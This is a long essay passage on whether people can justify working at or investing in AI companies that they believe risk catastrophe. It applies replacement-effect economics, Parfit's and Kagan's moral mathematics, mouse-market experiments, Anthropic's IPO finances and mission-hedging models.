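Economists can roughly estimate how many of the people who refuse to work in an industry will be replaced. When one qualified person withdraws, pay rises slightly, which attracts other workers but also leads companies to hire less. Suppose a 1% rise in pay attracts 2% more qualified workers and leads companies to cut hiring by 0.5%. Then 80% of those who withdraw are replaced (2 ÷ (2 + 0.5)), so five refusals leave the industry one worker smaller. If companies had a fixed number of posts and would pay whatever it took to fill them, everyone who withdrew would be replaced, though perhaps by someone less able.

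### Small chances of a very large harm

Even a worker whom nobody would replace might think that one person among thousands makes too little difference to matter. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes five mistakes in what he calls moral mathematics:

1. Treating a person's share of a total benefit or harm as the difference she makes.
2. Looking only at the effects of single acts and ignoring what a set of acts does together.
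3. Ignoring very small chances.
4. Ignoring very small effects on very many people.
5. Ignoring effects that nobody can perceive.

Critics of AI workers may make the first mistake. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) gives a version of the problem in which five people together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. Dividing the lives equally gives each person a share of five, but the fifth rescuer made no difference and should have gone to save somebody else. Likewise, an AI worker cannot learn what would happen if she left by dividing the danger from AI by the number of people who work on it.

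The other four mistakes make it too easy to excuse oneself. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference to whether he dies, but together they kill him. Parfit thinks each person acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together do harm. Someone who rejects that idea and counts only the difference each act makes still has to take small chances and small effects into account.

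In Glover's example of small effects, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the noticeable harm to each of a hundred people, which adds up to one lunch.

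A student in the class described in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) was unsure that this proves enough. Everybody in Los Angeles contributes to the smog, but nobody contributes much, so a driver could accept her share of the harm and still think driving was fine. That reply is reasonable for smog but less comforting when the harm is human extinction, because even a very small share of eight billion deaths can be a lot of people.

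Kagan uses buying a chicken as an example of a small chance of causing a large harm. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases therefore change nothing, but one in 25 causes a farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know where she is in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering 25 deaths, so she causes one death on average, the same as if the butcher ordered a new bird after every sale.

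Suppose that *n* people act, one of them triggers a total harm *B*, and nobody knows which. Each person's expected harm is *B*/*n*, the same as an equal share. If the acts also produce a total benefit *g*, divided equally, then each act has an expected value of *g*/*n* − *B*/*n*, which is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total benefit. So an equal share can be a sensible estimate of a person's expected effect after all, provided that she has no idea which act will trigger the harm.

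### What $40 million would have to outweigh

It is now possible to ask how small a worker's effect would have to be before her gains could outweigh it. Suppose that she gains $40 million, a little less than the average holding per employee at Anthropic's offering price. There are 8 billion people alive. Value each life at $1 million, which is low by the standards of rich countries, and ignore future generations. Extinction then costs $8,000 trillion, and the worker breaks even if she adds

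$40 million ÷ $8,000 trillion = 5 in a billion

to the probability of extinction. At that level, she causes 40 expected deaths and gains $1 million for each.

Suppose also that 20,000 people work for the leading developers and together add 10 percentage points to the risk. The average share is 0.1 ÷ 20,000, or 5 in a million, which is 1,000 times the break-even level. It amounts to 40,000 expected deaths per worker. If she relies on replacement alone, the replacement would have to be 99.9% complete. Someone who thinks that the companies add less risk needs less of an excuse:

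| Risk added by all 20,000 | Average share | Expected deaths per worker | Replacement needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 5 in a million | 40,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 percentage point | 5 in 10 million | 4,000 | 99% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 5 in 100 million | 400 | 90% |
| 0.01 percentage points | 5 in a billion | 40 | None |

Replacement of 99.9% is a very demanding standard. If she would have stayed in the job for four years, a thousandth of her work is about a day and a half. So if her refusal left the post empty for a week, replacement would fall below 99.9%, even if the person who filled it was just as good. With the 80% replacement from the hiring example, she would raise the probability of catastrophe by one in a million, which is 8,000 expected deaths.

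The whole result depends on the assumed 10 percentage points, and the calculation leaves out any good that AI would do. But cash-out reasoning starts from the belief that catastrophe is likely, so people who use it can't easily choose the bottom row of the table. They could if they thought that the danger came almost entirely from somebody else, such as a foreign government, and that these 20,000 people hardly added to it.

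The calculation counts everybody's life equally, whereas a purely selfish worker would count only her own. If she valued her life at $10 million, an extra 5 in a million chance of losing it would cost her $50. She could be right that the job is worth it for her, but she would learn almost nothing from that about the harm to everyone else.

### Why one more worker may add less than the average

The average share is different from the effect of adding one more worker, partly because jobs vary. Some of the 20,000 workers may even reduce the risk by making the models safer. An administrator who adds a thousandth of the average would break even whether or not someone else would have taken the job.

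Another reason is that each extra worker usually adds less than the one before. Suppose the total danger grows with the square root of the number of workers, so that four times as many people would double it. One more person then adds half the average share, or 2.5 in a million, which is still 500 times the break-even level. For diminishing returns alone to excuse her, doubling the whole workforce would have to raise the risk from 10 percentage points to only about 10.007. But the discounts multiply, so if her effect before replacement is a tenth of the average, and replacement would cancel 99% of it, her effect falls to the break-even level.

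The philosopher Mark Budolfson thinks a single person's effect can differ from the average by much more than this. His paper *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (2018) argues against the reply that Kagan and others make. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains one of his points, that supply chains have buffers and a person may know enough about them to be confident she is far from any threshold.

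Suppose a shop almost always sells between 980 and 1,020 chickens a week. It changes its order only when sales fall below 900 or rise above 1,100, and then by 200 birds. A customer who knew nothing about its sales might give herself a 1 in 200 chance of triggering a change, but if she knew the figures, she could be nearly certain that she wouldn't. An AI company may have buffers too. If it can't start training its next model until new chips arrive, having one researcher more or fewer may not change the date.

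*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) makes the good reply that buffers affect groups too. If a company could lose 50 researchers without slowing down, 50 who left together would achieve as little as one who left alone. The group's excuse is then as good as the individual's, at least until the group is big enough to exceed the buffer. Someone who thinks 500 departures would help has to say how many it takes for the effect to begin, and unless she knows, there is some chance that her own departure would trigger it.

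Kagan also has to deal with cases that seem to have no trigger. He imagines a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. No single switch changes how the victim feels, but all of them together cause agony. He answers that the victim must begin to feel differently somewhere in the sequence, so at least one switch matters and the case does involve a trigger. Julia Nefsky, another philosopher, replied in 2011 that this conclusion is hasty. Nobody becomes bald by losing one particular hair, and pain might worsen just as gradually, with no switch making a morally relevant difference. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends Kagan's side, arguing that either many of the contributions make very small differences or a few of them make large ones.

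For AI workers, Nefsky's objection to Kagan seems less important than Budolfson's. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, so nobody has to ask whether a slightly larger extinction would be noticeable. What matters is how much each worker changes the probability, and a buffer could in principle reduce that a great deal. But a worker needs evidence that she is inside one. Her pay suggests the opposite, because companies don't usually offer large packages to people whom they expect to make no difference. (The value of the original offer is a better guide than $40 million, much of which may have come from a later rise in the share price.)

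Suppose that each year of delay in advanced AI reduces the risk of extinction by one percentage point, because people use the year to make it safer. At that rate, a change in risk of 5 in a billion corresponds to about 16 seconds of delay. A worker who brought advanced AI forward by a minute would do more harm than $40 million could outweigh.

A defender of her job can object that delay also leads to deaths. About two people die every second, so if advanced AI would end nearly all disease and ageing, a delay of 16 seconds would lead to around 30 deaths, not far below the 40 expected deaths. This objection is serious for anyone who thinks advanced AI will probably go well, but someone who thinks it will probably go badly has to discount those 30 deaths heavily. The two figures are close only because the calculation leaves out everyone who might be born later.

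One more worker can also add more to the danger than the average worker does. A researcher might find a method that every company then copies, or her company's success might make its rivals hurry. These possibilities are easy to forget because most workers never have such an effect. But a worker with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having 1,000 times the average effect has, from that chance alone, an expected effect equal to the average.

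### How people use the excuse in experiments

Economists have tested how people behave when they can share or shift the responsibility for a death. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Germany money to let a laboratory mouse die. The mice were healthy but surplus, and the laboratory would otherwise have killed them all, so the experiment saved some.

In one version of the experiment, each person chose alone between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life, and 46% took the money. In another, a seller entrusted with a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price. In that version, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76% were.

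Most of the increase in this experiment must have a cause other than the replacement excuse, though people often cite the experiment as evidence that markets encourage that excuse. Most of the increase had already appeared when a seller faced only one buyer and could save the mouse by refusing, so she had no replacement to blame. The figure rose by just four more points in the larger market, where a disappointed buyer could go to another seller. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagmur Özdemir later concluded that repetition explained the effect better than markets did, because the sellers bargained over several rounds, while the people who chose alone did so once.

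Falk, Thomas Neuber and Szech tested more directly how people act when their choice may make no difference, in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). They put people in groups of eight and assigned each group eight mice. Everyone decided at the same time, and all eight mice died if at least one person chose the money. More people chose the money than when each decided alone about one mouse. People's beliefs about whether their choice would be decisive explained much of the difference.

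Those beliefs were fairly sensible. If each of the other seven has a 46% chance of taking the money, the chance that all of them refuse is a little over 1%. Taking the money therefore kills about a tenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse for someone who decides alone, so a person who cares only about results has a much better reason to take it in the group. Yet if all eight people have a 46% chance of taking it, the chance that all the mice die is more than 99%.

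In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir studied the excuse that someone else will do it if you don't. They let some people take a selfish action knowing that someone else could take it if they refused. Knowing this made people more selfish only when there was no clear social norm against the action.

The experiments involved mice and small sums of money, which are very different from a career in AI, and they show when people find the excuse persuasive, not when it is correct. But there is no settled norm about working for an AI company, which some people regard as an honour and others as a disgrace. If the last result carries over, people in this kind of job will find it easy to say that somebody else would have done it.

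### The dispute over jobs at AI companies

In *Debate*, on the forum LessWrong, Ben and Lawrence debated whether it is ethical to work at companies that make AI more capable. Their sides were assigned at random, and they spent less than two hours looking for the strongest arguments, so the debate is a better guide to the arguments than to what either of them believes.

Ben, who had to defend taking the jobs, accepted that the companies risk causing extinction and did not use the replacement excuse. He gave four reasons for joining anyway. A person might have a concrete plan for preventing the disaster, and he thought a 10% chance of success would be enough. She might limit the damage from inside, and resign publicly if something especially bad happened. She might use a senior position to warn outsiders. Finally, and much more hesitantly, he suggested that it might be worth having some opponents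 of the project in power even if they had no concrete plan. He added that only a handful of people should do this, since a company could end up with half its staff opposed in spirit to what they were building.

Lawrence, who wrote his opening statement without having read Ben's, argued that one more person joining the developers almost certainly has a bad effect. He said that high pay and status already attract too many people and make it hard for them to think clearly once they are inside, and that research intended to make AI safer often ends up making it more useful. He made an exception for independent-minded researchers who need access to a company's unreleased models and are free to study what they like, but thought almost nobody meets all these conditions.

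By the end, Lawrence and Ben agreed that joining a developer could be right in principle but rarely is in practice. Lawrence guessed that, of the thousands who had joined citing safety, fewer than ten had really been in one of Ben's four situations. He gave no list, so the number is only an impression.

They disagreed more about what the workers would otherwise do. Lawrence thought that most had better ways to reduce the danger, in independent research or policy. Ben guessed that the companies employed about 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, and doubted that outside organisations could absorb that many. He thought most would take another well-paid technology job instead. A worker's alternative matters as much as who would be hired in her place, because her effect includes whatever she gives up doing. But if Lawrence is right about the average effect, even an ordinary technology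 job would be an improvement for somebody who joins to make models more capable.

A reader who commented on the debate thought both debaters had missed the best argument for joining, which is that a less careful company may take the lead if careful people refuse to work for the most careful one. Replacement then becomes a reason to join, because the whole company would be replaced rather than one employee. Dario Amodei makes a similar argument on Anthropic's behalf. But the argument is stronger for a company than for any one employee, and it fails if the careful company mainly speeds up the others.

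The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced this choice in 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology such companies are building had, in his view, a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for preventing this. He still thought he could do good there. Whether the world is safer with him working on Claude's character is a separate question from whether Anthropic makes it safer.

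That distinction is sound. Somebody could think a company should not exist and still reduce the harm it does by working there. But the reasoning holds only if he would do the job noticeably better than the next person, and Anthropic can hire other thoughtful people. Being replaceable reduces the good a worker does as well as the harm. If an engineer says anyone could have trained the model in her place, she can't also take full credit for training it carefully, unless she has reason to think the next person would have been careless.

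Carlsmith's comparison also has to include what he could have done against the companies from outside, such as working for a treaty to limit AI. Joining would not necessarily rule that out, but it might make him less credible, or less willing to say unwelcome things about his employer. As a partial safeguard against this reluctance, Ben suggested that a new employee could publish beforehand the conditions under which she would leave, and appoint three outsiders to review her position every quarter, promising to resign if two of them told her to. Lawrence doubted that many people would agree to this, or that a company would hire them if they did.

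## Whether owning shares makes the danger worse

An investor does no work for an AI company, and if she buys her shares on the stock market, her money goes to the previous owner rather than the company. It is therefore less obvious how she could add to the danger than how an engineer could. Some people who expect AI shares to do very well still don't buy them, because they want the technology to develop more slowly and think that buying would speed it up a little. Others think one person's effect is too small to justify giving up the returns, especially if they would use the money to reduce the danger. To choose between these views, an investor has to know how buying shares changes what a company does.

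### How a purchase reaches the company

Buying shares affects a company mainly through the share price. The buyer may have to offer a slightly higher price to persuade a current owner to sell. At a higher price, each dollar buys a smaller part of the company's future profits, so shareholders accept a lower return and the company's cost of capital falls.

Suppose a company is expected to pay $10 a share every year for ever. A buyer at $100 earns 10% a year, and a buyer at $101 earns 9.9%. The company is considering a data centre that would return 9.95%. It should issue shares to build the data centre if the price is $101, but not if it is $100, because new shareholders would then want more than the project would earn. A small change in share price therefore matters only for projects whose expected return was already close to what shareholders require.

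A higher share price also lets a company raise the same amount of money with fewer new shares. Raising $10 billion takes 80 million new shares at $125 each, but about 79.4 million at $126. The same goes for buying another company with shares, or for paying staff with them, as Anthropic does on a very large scale. Lenders may also charge less interest if they take the high price as a sign that the company can repay them.

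A higher share price helps only a company that is issuing shares or borrowing. A company that is buying back its shares has to pay more for them. In *Ethical AI investments?*, an older LessWrong discussion, one participant tried to estimate the effect of selling shares in Microsoft, which was buying back more shares than it issued. The participant guessed that selling $300,000 of shares would lower the price by a cent for a month, and that this would cost Microsoft about $5,000 in extra interest. If a tenth of Microsoft's spending went on AI, the sale would cut its AI spending by $500. Nearly every number in the estimate is a guess, as the participant admitted, but the method is sensible. An investor needs to know how far her trade moves the price, how long the change lasts, how much money the company is raising, and what it would do with more.

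The same participant suggested that a company gains at most a dollar from each dollar people spend on its existing shares, because if it gained more, it would buy the shares itself.

### Where the listing money went

New shares are different, because the company gets the money. Anthropic's listing in November consisted almost entirely of new shares. The offering came to $81.3 billion when the company set the price, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) put Anthropic's part at about $79.4 billion. The banks then used an option to buy another 147 million shares from the company. That brought the offering to $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees, according to its closing announcement (2026). The remaining $2 billion or so went to the seven co-founders, the only existing owners who sold shares (Mascarenhas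 and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*).

Seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia, privately bought another $26 billion of new shares. In total, investors paid $119.5 billion, and about 98% of it went to Anthropic.

Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the $10 billion from Google and $2.5 billion from AMD in the listing counted towards financing the two companies had already promised. Anthropic got that $12.5 billion earlier and with fewer conditions, but can draw that much less later. The listing therefore raised roughly $105 billion that no investor had already promised. Trading since then has only moved money between investors.

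A person who bought shares in the offering sent her money to Anthropic, but she probably didn't change how much it received. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, so if she had withdrawn, the banks would have sold her shares to somebody else at the same $83. The argument that someone else would take her place is stronger for an investor than for an engineer, because the next engineer may be less able but the next investor's money is worth the same.

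Together, the orders did increase the amount Anthropic received. It had first offered 801.4 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have brought it about $59 billion at the middle of that range. Strong demand let it sell 956.4 million at $83, for an extra $20 billion, even before the banks used their option to buy more shares.

How much the extra money will speed Anthropic up is also unclear. At the end of June it already had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised. But Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that it has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly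 all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Another $10,000, or even $10 million, would make little difference to a company in this position, but another $100 billion would make it much safer to sign contracts for computing power years ahead.

### The case that selling achieves almost nothing

When an investor sells shares for ethical reasons, someone without those scruples buys them. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) calculates the discount that buyer needs. The discount depends on how much of all invested money belongs to ethical investors, how much of the market they avoid, and how closely returns on the avoided shares follow those on other shares.

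The last of these does most of the work. Neutral investors who buy the unwanted shares end up with too many oil companies, say, and too few software companies. If the two kinds of share rose and fell together perfectly, the neutral investors wouldn't mind at all, and selling would have no effect on the price. They want a discount only for the risk that they can't spread. In a simple version of such a model, the result is roughly:

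rise in cost of capital = *P* × *s*/(1 − *s*) × *d* × (1 − *r*²)

Suppose the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rather than safe bonds (*P*) is 6 percentage points, ethical investors hold 2% of the money (*s*) and avoid a quarter of the market (*d*), and the correlation between the avoided shares and the rest (*r*) is 0.925, where 1 means they move together perfectly. The cost of capital then rises by about 0.0044 percentage points, or 0.44 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point).

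*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) gives the same estimate for the United States, 0.44 basis points, with ethical money at less than 2% of stock market wealth and about a quarter of companies targeted. A trade group for ethical investors counts far more money as ethical. Using its figure raises the estimate to 8 basis points, which is still too small to affect companies' decisions, according to the interview in *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* (Stanford Graduate School of Business).

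*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an arrangement under which Broadcom, a chip company, can lend Anthropic money for its chip rent. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion, a year's interest at 9% would be $3.8 billion, and another 0.44 basis points would add less than $2 million. In the simple formula above, ethical investors would need about 82% of all the money to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point.

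Some studies of actual returns find much bigger differences. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a 2019 study in which companies with worse environmental and social scores had higher expected returns, by 13 basis points a month for a typical difference in score. That is about 1.6 percentage points a year, more than 350 times the model's estimate. But the study doesn't show that ethical selling caused the gap, because companies with bad scores may also face more lawsuits or stricter regulation, and even investors with no ethical concerns would want a higher return for that risk.

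### Why prices might move much further

*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2020) poses a serious challenge to the view that neutral investors offset almost all of the effect of other people's purchases on share prices. It estimates that each dollar people move into the US stock market raises the market's total value by about $5. In standard theory the effect should be tiny, because other investors would sell as soon as shares became slightly overpriced.

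Gabaix and Koijen's explanation is that much of the money sits in funds that can't do this. Suppose one fund owns all the shares and must keep 80% of its assets in them. It has $80 of shares and $20 of cash. A saver gives the fund another dollar. The fund tries to buy 80 cents' worth of shares, but nobody else has any to sell, so the price rises until shares are again 80% of the fund's assets. That happens when the shares are worth $84, because with $21 of cash the fund then has $105 in total. Trying to buy 80 cents' worth of shares has raised their total value by $4, or $5 for each dollar the fund tried to spend.

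The two results are easier to compare as effects per dollar. If a company pays out 3% of its share price each year, an increase of 0.44 basis points in its cost of capital lowers the price by about 0.15% (0.0044 ÷ 3). Ethical investors with 2% of the money would otherwise have owned about 2% of the shares, so they sell $2 of every $100. The total value falls by 15 cents, or around 7 cents for each dollar sold. The other estimate is $5 per dollar, about 70 times as large.

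Both could be right, because they describe different trades. An investor who sells an oil company's shares to buy a software company's leaves the amount of money in the stock market unchanged, and plenty of people are willing to swap one share for another. An investor who sells shares to hold bonds or cash needs others to own more shares overall, and many funds have rules against that. The 7-cent figure is therefore closer for someone who sells Anthropic shares to buy a drug company's, and the $5 figure is closer for someone who moves all her savings out of shares. But when she does that, most of the fall is in the shares of companies that have nothing to do with AI.

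An AI company probably falls somewhere between the two. Anthropic's shares have swung by tens of per cent within weeks, and no other listed company is a close substitute, so a neutral investor would want a bigger discount for holding too much of it than for holding too much of a quarter of the market. Index funds also weaken the neutral buyers' response, because they hold each company in proportion to its size and don't buy more when its price dips. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* repeats an estimate of roughly $19 billion in index-fund demand for Anthropic's shares. The more shares these funds hold, the fewer investors are left to buy what ethical investors sell. A middle assumption of $1 for each dollar seems reasonable, though nobody has measured it for Anthropic.

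Anthropic is worth about $1.7 trillion, so even if each dollar invested adds $1 to that value, a $10,000 purchase should raise a share price of $126 by less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. If share prices move only in whole cents, most purchases of this size would not change the price, but about one in 13,000 would move it by a whole cent. The average effect is therefore the same, as with the butcher's chickens.

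A better reply is that the effect may not last. Professional investors with a firm view of what Anthropic is worth will sell when its shares become too expensive, and her purchase then does little except give them a slightly better price. How quickly they sell matters a great deal, because a price rise that reverses within a day affects nothing unless the company is raising money that day.

### Selling the shares or voting with them

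Making capital more expensive can also backfire. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023), Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that "brown" companies, such as makers of building materials, polluted more when their financing costs rose and less when they fell. A cleaner plant requires a large investment that pays off slowly, and a company short of money tends to keep the old one running. "Green" companies, such as insurers, barely changed because they had little pollution to cut. An insurer that emits one tonne per million dollars of revenue would save less by eliminating its emissions than a cement company that emits 1,000 tonnes on the same revenue would save by cutting 1%.

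An AI developer short of money might likewise cut safety research first, or release a model early to bring in revenue. Having more than $100 billion in the bank makes it easier for Anthropic to delay training its next large model by six weeks, as it has done. But I think most of the result doesn't apply to AI. A cement works keeps polluting without new investment, whereas the catastrophe people fear from AI would come mainly from models that nobody has built yet, and building them takes enormous new investment. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company with that plan would probably spend most of any extra money on going faster.

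Shareholders can also keep their shares and vote. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared voting with selling in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, voting leads companies to do what is best for society if most shareholders care even slightly about other people and spread their money widely. Selling usually doesn't, because each ethical seller lowers the share price, which makes the shares more attractive to everyone else.

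Suppose a proposal would cost a company $1 billion and prevent $2 billion of harm to other people. A woman who owns a ten-millionth of the company would lose $100 if it passed. Her vote matters only if it decides the result, and in that case she is choosing between $100 for herself and $2 billion for others. She should vote for it if she cares even a twenty-millionth as much about other people's losses as about her own. She would have to care much more about others to sell her shares, because she would give up whatever extra return she expected and barely change anything.

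Berk and van Binsbergen also favour voting. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they advise people to buy shares in companies they object to and press the managers to change. The argument should be even stronger for AI, because shareholders would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so they have a selfish reason to vote for caution.

But Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Shareholders with a general vote elect only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, chooses the other four. The shares that Google, Nvidia and the other private buyers received carry no general vote.

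This structure may be good for safety, since it also stops shareholders from demanding more speed. But it means that somebody who buys Anthropic's shares in order to influence it has bought almost no influence. She would do better at a listed chipmaker where each share carries a vote, provided that many other shareholders agree with her. (Many shareholder proposals in the United States are only advisory, so the managers can ignore them even if they pass.)

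### Comparing investments

The table shows what $10,000 might do in different investments. It assumes that each dollar spent on a company's existing shares raises its total value by $1, that the effect lasts a year, and that Anthropic issues new shares worth 2% of its value in that time, for pay and fundraising together. Buying $10,000 of existing shares would then bring Anthropic an extra $200.

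| How a person invests $10,000 | Who receives the money | Extra money for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shares in the oversubscribed offering | Almost all to Anthropic | Close to nothing, since another buyer was waiting |
| Anthropic shares on the stock market | The previous owner | About $200 |
| An index fund with 2% in Anthropic | Previous owners of many companies | About $4 through Anthropic |
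| A chipmaker that buys back its own shares | The previous owner | Roughly nothing |
| New shares in a young private developer that has no other investor | The developer | Up to $10,000 |
| A bet that Anthropic's price will fall | Nobody at the company | About $200 less while the bet lasts |

An early private investor can make an unusually large difference, because a start-up that can't find anyone else to fund it may have to shrink or close. This stops being true once the company is famous. By May 2026 Anthropic could raise $65 billion in a single private round, so one more investor mattered very little. When someone buys a private stake from an employee, the money goes to the employee, but the purchase still helps the company, because it can pay staff in shares more easily if they know they will be able to sell them.

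A listed chipmaker such as Nvidia makes so much money that it hardly needs new shareholders, and a higher share price makes its buybacks more expensive. Its customers help it far more than new shareholders do. A participant in *Ethical AI investments?* made this point about people who sell their technology shares but keep buying computers. Similarly, somebody who avoids Anthropic's shares but pays $100 a month for Claude gives the company $1,200 a year, less the cost of serving her. That is probably several times what she would contribute by owning $10,000 of its shares.

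A short seller pushes the price down when she opens her bet and up again when she closes it, so her effect lasts only as long as the bet does. Her trade would matter most just before the company raised money. Shorting is a weak and risky way to slow AI, but unlike most ways of profiting from AI, it pushes very slightly in the safer direction.

Even a $200 contribution may do far more harm than the investor's profit can outweigh. On the most pessimistic assumptions used for workers, in which the leading developers add 10 percentage points to the risk of extinction, the expected harm is $800 trillion. Suppose that these developers spend $2 trillion and that each dollar does an equal part of the harm. Then each dollar does $400 of expected harm, and $200 does $80,000. An investor who makes a 50% profit on her $10,000 gains only $5,000.

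If the effect on the price is only 7 cents for each dollar, she contributes $14 and does $5,600 of expected harm, about the same as her profit. So whether her investment is defensible on its results could depend on how far trades move prices, which economists dispute. Two other discounts may make the harm small whichever economists are right. A company with more than $100 billion in the bank may turn only a tenth of an extra dollar into faster progress, and someone who thinks that the developers add 0.1 percentage points to the risk should divide the harm by 100. With both discounts, even the $200 does only $80 of expected harm. For an index fund, the $4 does $1,600 of expected harm on the pessimistic assumptions, before counting other AI companies, and $1.60 with both discounts. These estimates leave out two other possible effects: millions of shareholders may oppose regulation that lowers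 the value of their savings, and owning the shares may bias a person's judgement of the danger.

The comparison should also count only the gain over the next best investment, since an investor who avoids AI shares can put her money there instead. If, as Berk and van Binsbergen find, other shares are such good substitutes that selling hardly hurts a company, then selling hardly hurts the seller either. She makes a real sacrifice only if she expects AI shares to do much better than everything else.

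## Whether the gains can be used to reduce the harm

Some people who expect a catastrophe want the money to help prevent it. They may accept that working at an AI company or buying its shares adds slightly to the danger, but they think they can reduce the danger by more if they donate what they earn. An investor may also have reason to choose AI shares over others because those shares might pay best when money for safety is most useful.

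### Divest, disregard or double down

Foundations usually either divest from companies they object to or disregard the objection. Those that divest sell the shares or never buy them, while the others invest for the best return and spend the returns on good works. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, proposed that a foundation might instead double down by buying more of these shares than an ordinary investor would. She called this mission hedging. If people smoke more, tobacco shares will probably rise, so a foundation that fights lung cancer and owns those shares will have more money when there is more smoking to fight. If people give up smoking, the foundation will have less money but will also need less for this work.

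In her model, a foundation chooses its investments, and then chance determines both their returns and the amount of harmful activity in the world. The foundation spends everything it has on reducing that activity. The benefit of moving a dollar from an ordinary share into an objectionable one is then roughly:

average(*V*) × average(*R*) + covariance(*V*, *R*) − costs

Here *V* is how much good an extra dollar does for the foundation's mission, and *R* is how much more the objectionable share returns than the ordinary one. The covariance is positive if *V* and *R* tend to be high at the same time. The costs are any donations the foundation loses by owning the share, any harmful activity it causes by investing, and its managers' distaste for the company.

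Divesting is best when holding the shares has serious drawbacks, for instance when even a small holding would drive donors away. A foundation can safely disregard its objection to a company when the drawbacks are negligible and the company does no better or worse when the foundation needs money. Doubling down is best when the benefit of higher returns in times of need, together with any difference in average returns, outweighs the drawbacks. Roth Tran found that 64% of private foundations in the United States received no donations in 2011, so most had no donors to lose. She also thinks a single foundation's purchases rarely affect what a large company does.

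An extra dollar has to do more good when there is more of the harmful activity, and Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might. First, some remedies work on a fixed share of the problem. If an advertising campaign persuades 1% of smokers to quit, it helps 100,000 people when there are 10 million smokers and 200,000 when there are 20 million. Second, additional harm can do more damage when much has already been done, as when a species loses the last of its habitat.

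In the American Economic Association interview *Mission insurance* (2019), Roth Tran called this "a specific strategy for specific foundations". A university's purpose is to educate people, and it doesn't particularly need more money when oil companies do well, so it gains nothing from this hedge and may reasonably divest.

### Two possible worlds

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, soon applied the idea to AI. A donor who fears AI could buy shares in the companies building it and give the profits to groups that guard against the danger. Similarly, someone could take a position at one of these companies so that she could raise the alarm if it was about to do something especially dangerous.

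Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the dangerous one, a dollar given to safety work does 3 units of good, and in the safe one it does 1. A donor can hold $100 in cash or buy $100 of shares that will be worth $150 in one world and $50 in the other.

| What the donor holds | Good done in the dangerous world | Good done in the safe world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 in both worlds | 300 | 100 | 200 |
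| $150 if dangerous, $50 if safe | 450 | 50 | 250 |
| $50 if dangerous, $150 if safe | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The shares that do well in the dangerous world are worth $100 on average, no more than the cash, but she does 25% more good with them. Even if they were worth a fifth less in each world ($120 and $40), she would do as much good with them as with the cash.

*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* corrects the usual account of why this works. The 50 extra units come from having more money in worlds where a dollar does more good, and those aren't necessarily the worlds where things are going badly. If safety work would achieve most in a world where AI develops slowly and governments are willing to listen, the donor should want shares that do well in that world. She would do more good on average, but she would make the good world much better and the bad world slightly worse, which is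 the opposite of a hedge. The post calls this "mission leveraging" and uses "mission-correlated investing" to cover both leveraging and hedging. A donor choosing shares therefore has to forecast what her gifts will achieve in each future, which is harder than forecasting how dangerous each will be.

### How a little extra danger can cancel the gain

So far the example assumes that buying the shares doesn't affect how likely each world is. Suppose the dangerous world is a million units worse than the safe one. The donor then loses her whole gain of 50 units if her purchase raises the chance of the dangerous world by 1 in 20,000, from 50% to 50.005%. If the dangerous world is a billion units worse, an increase of 1 in 20 million is enough.

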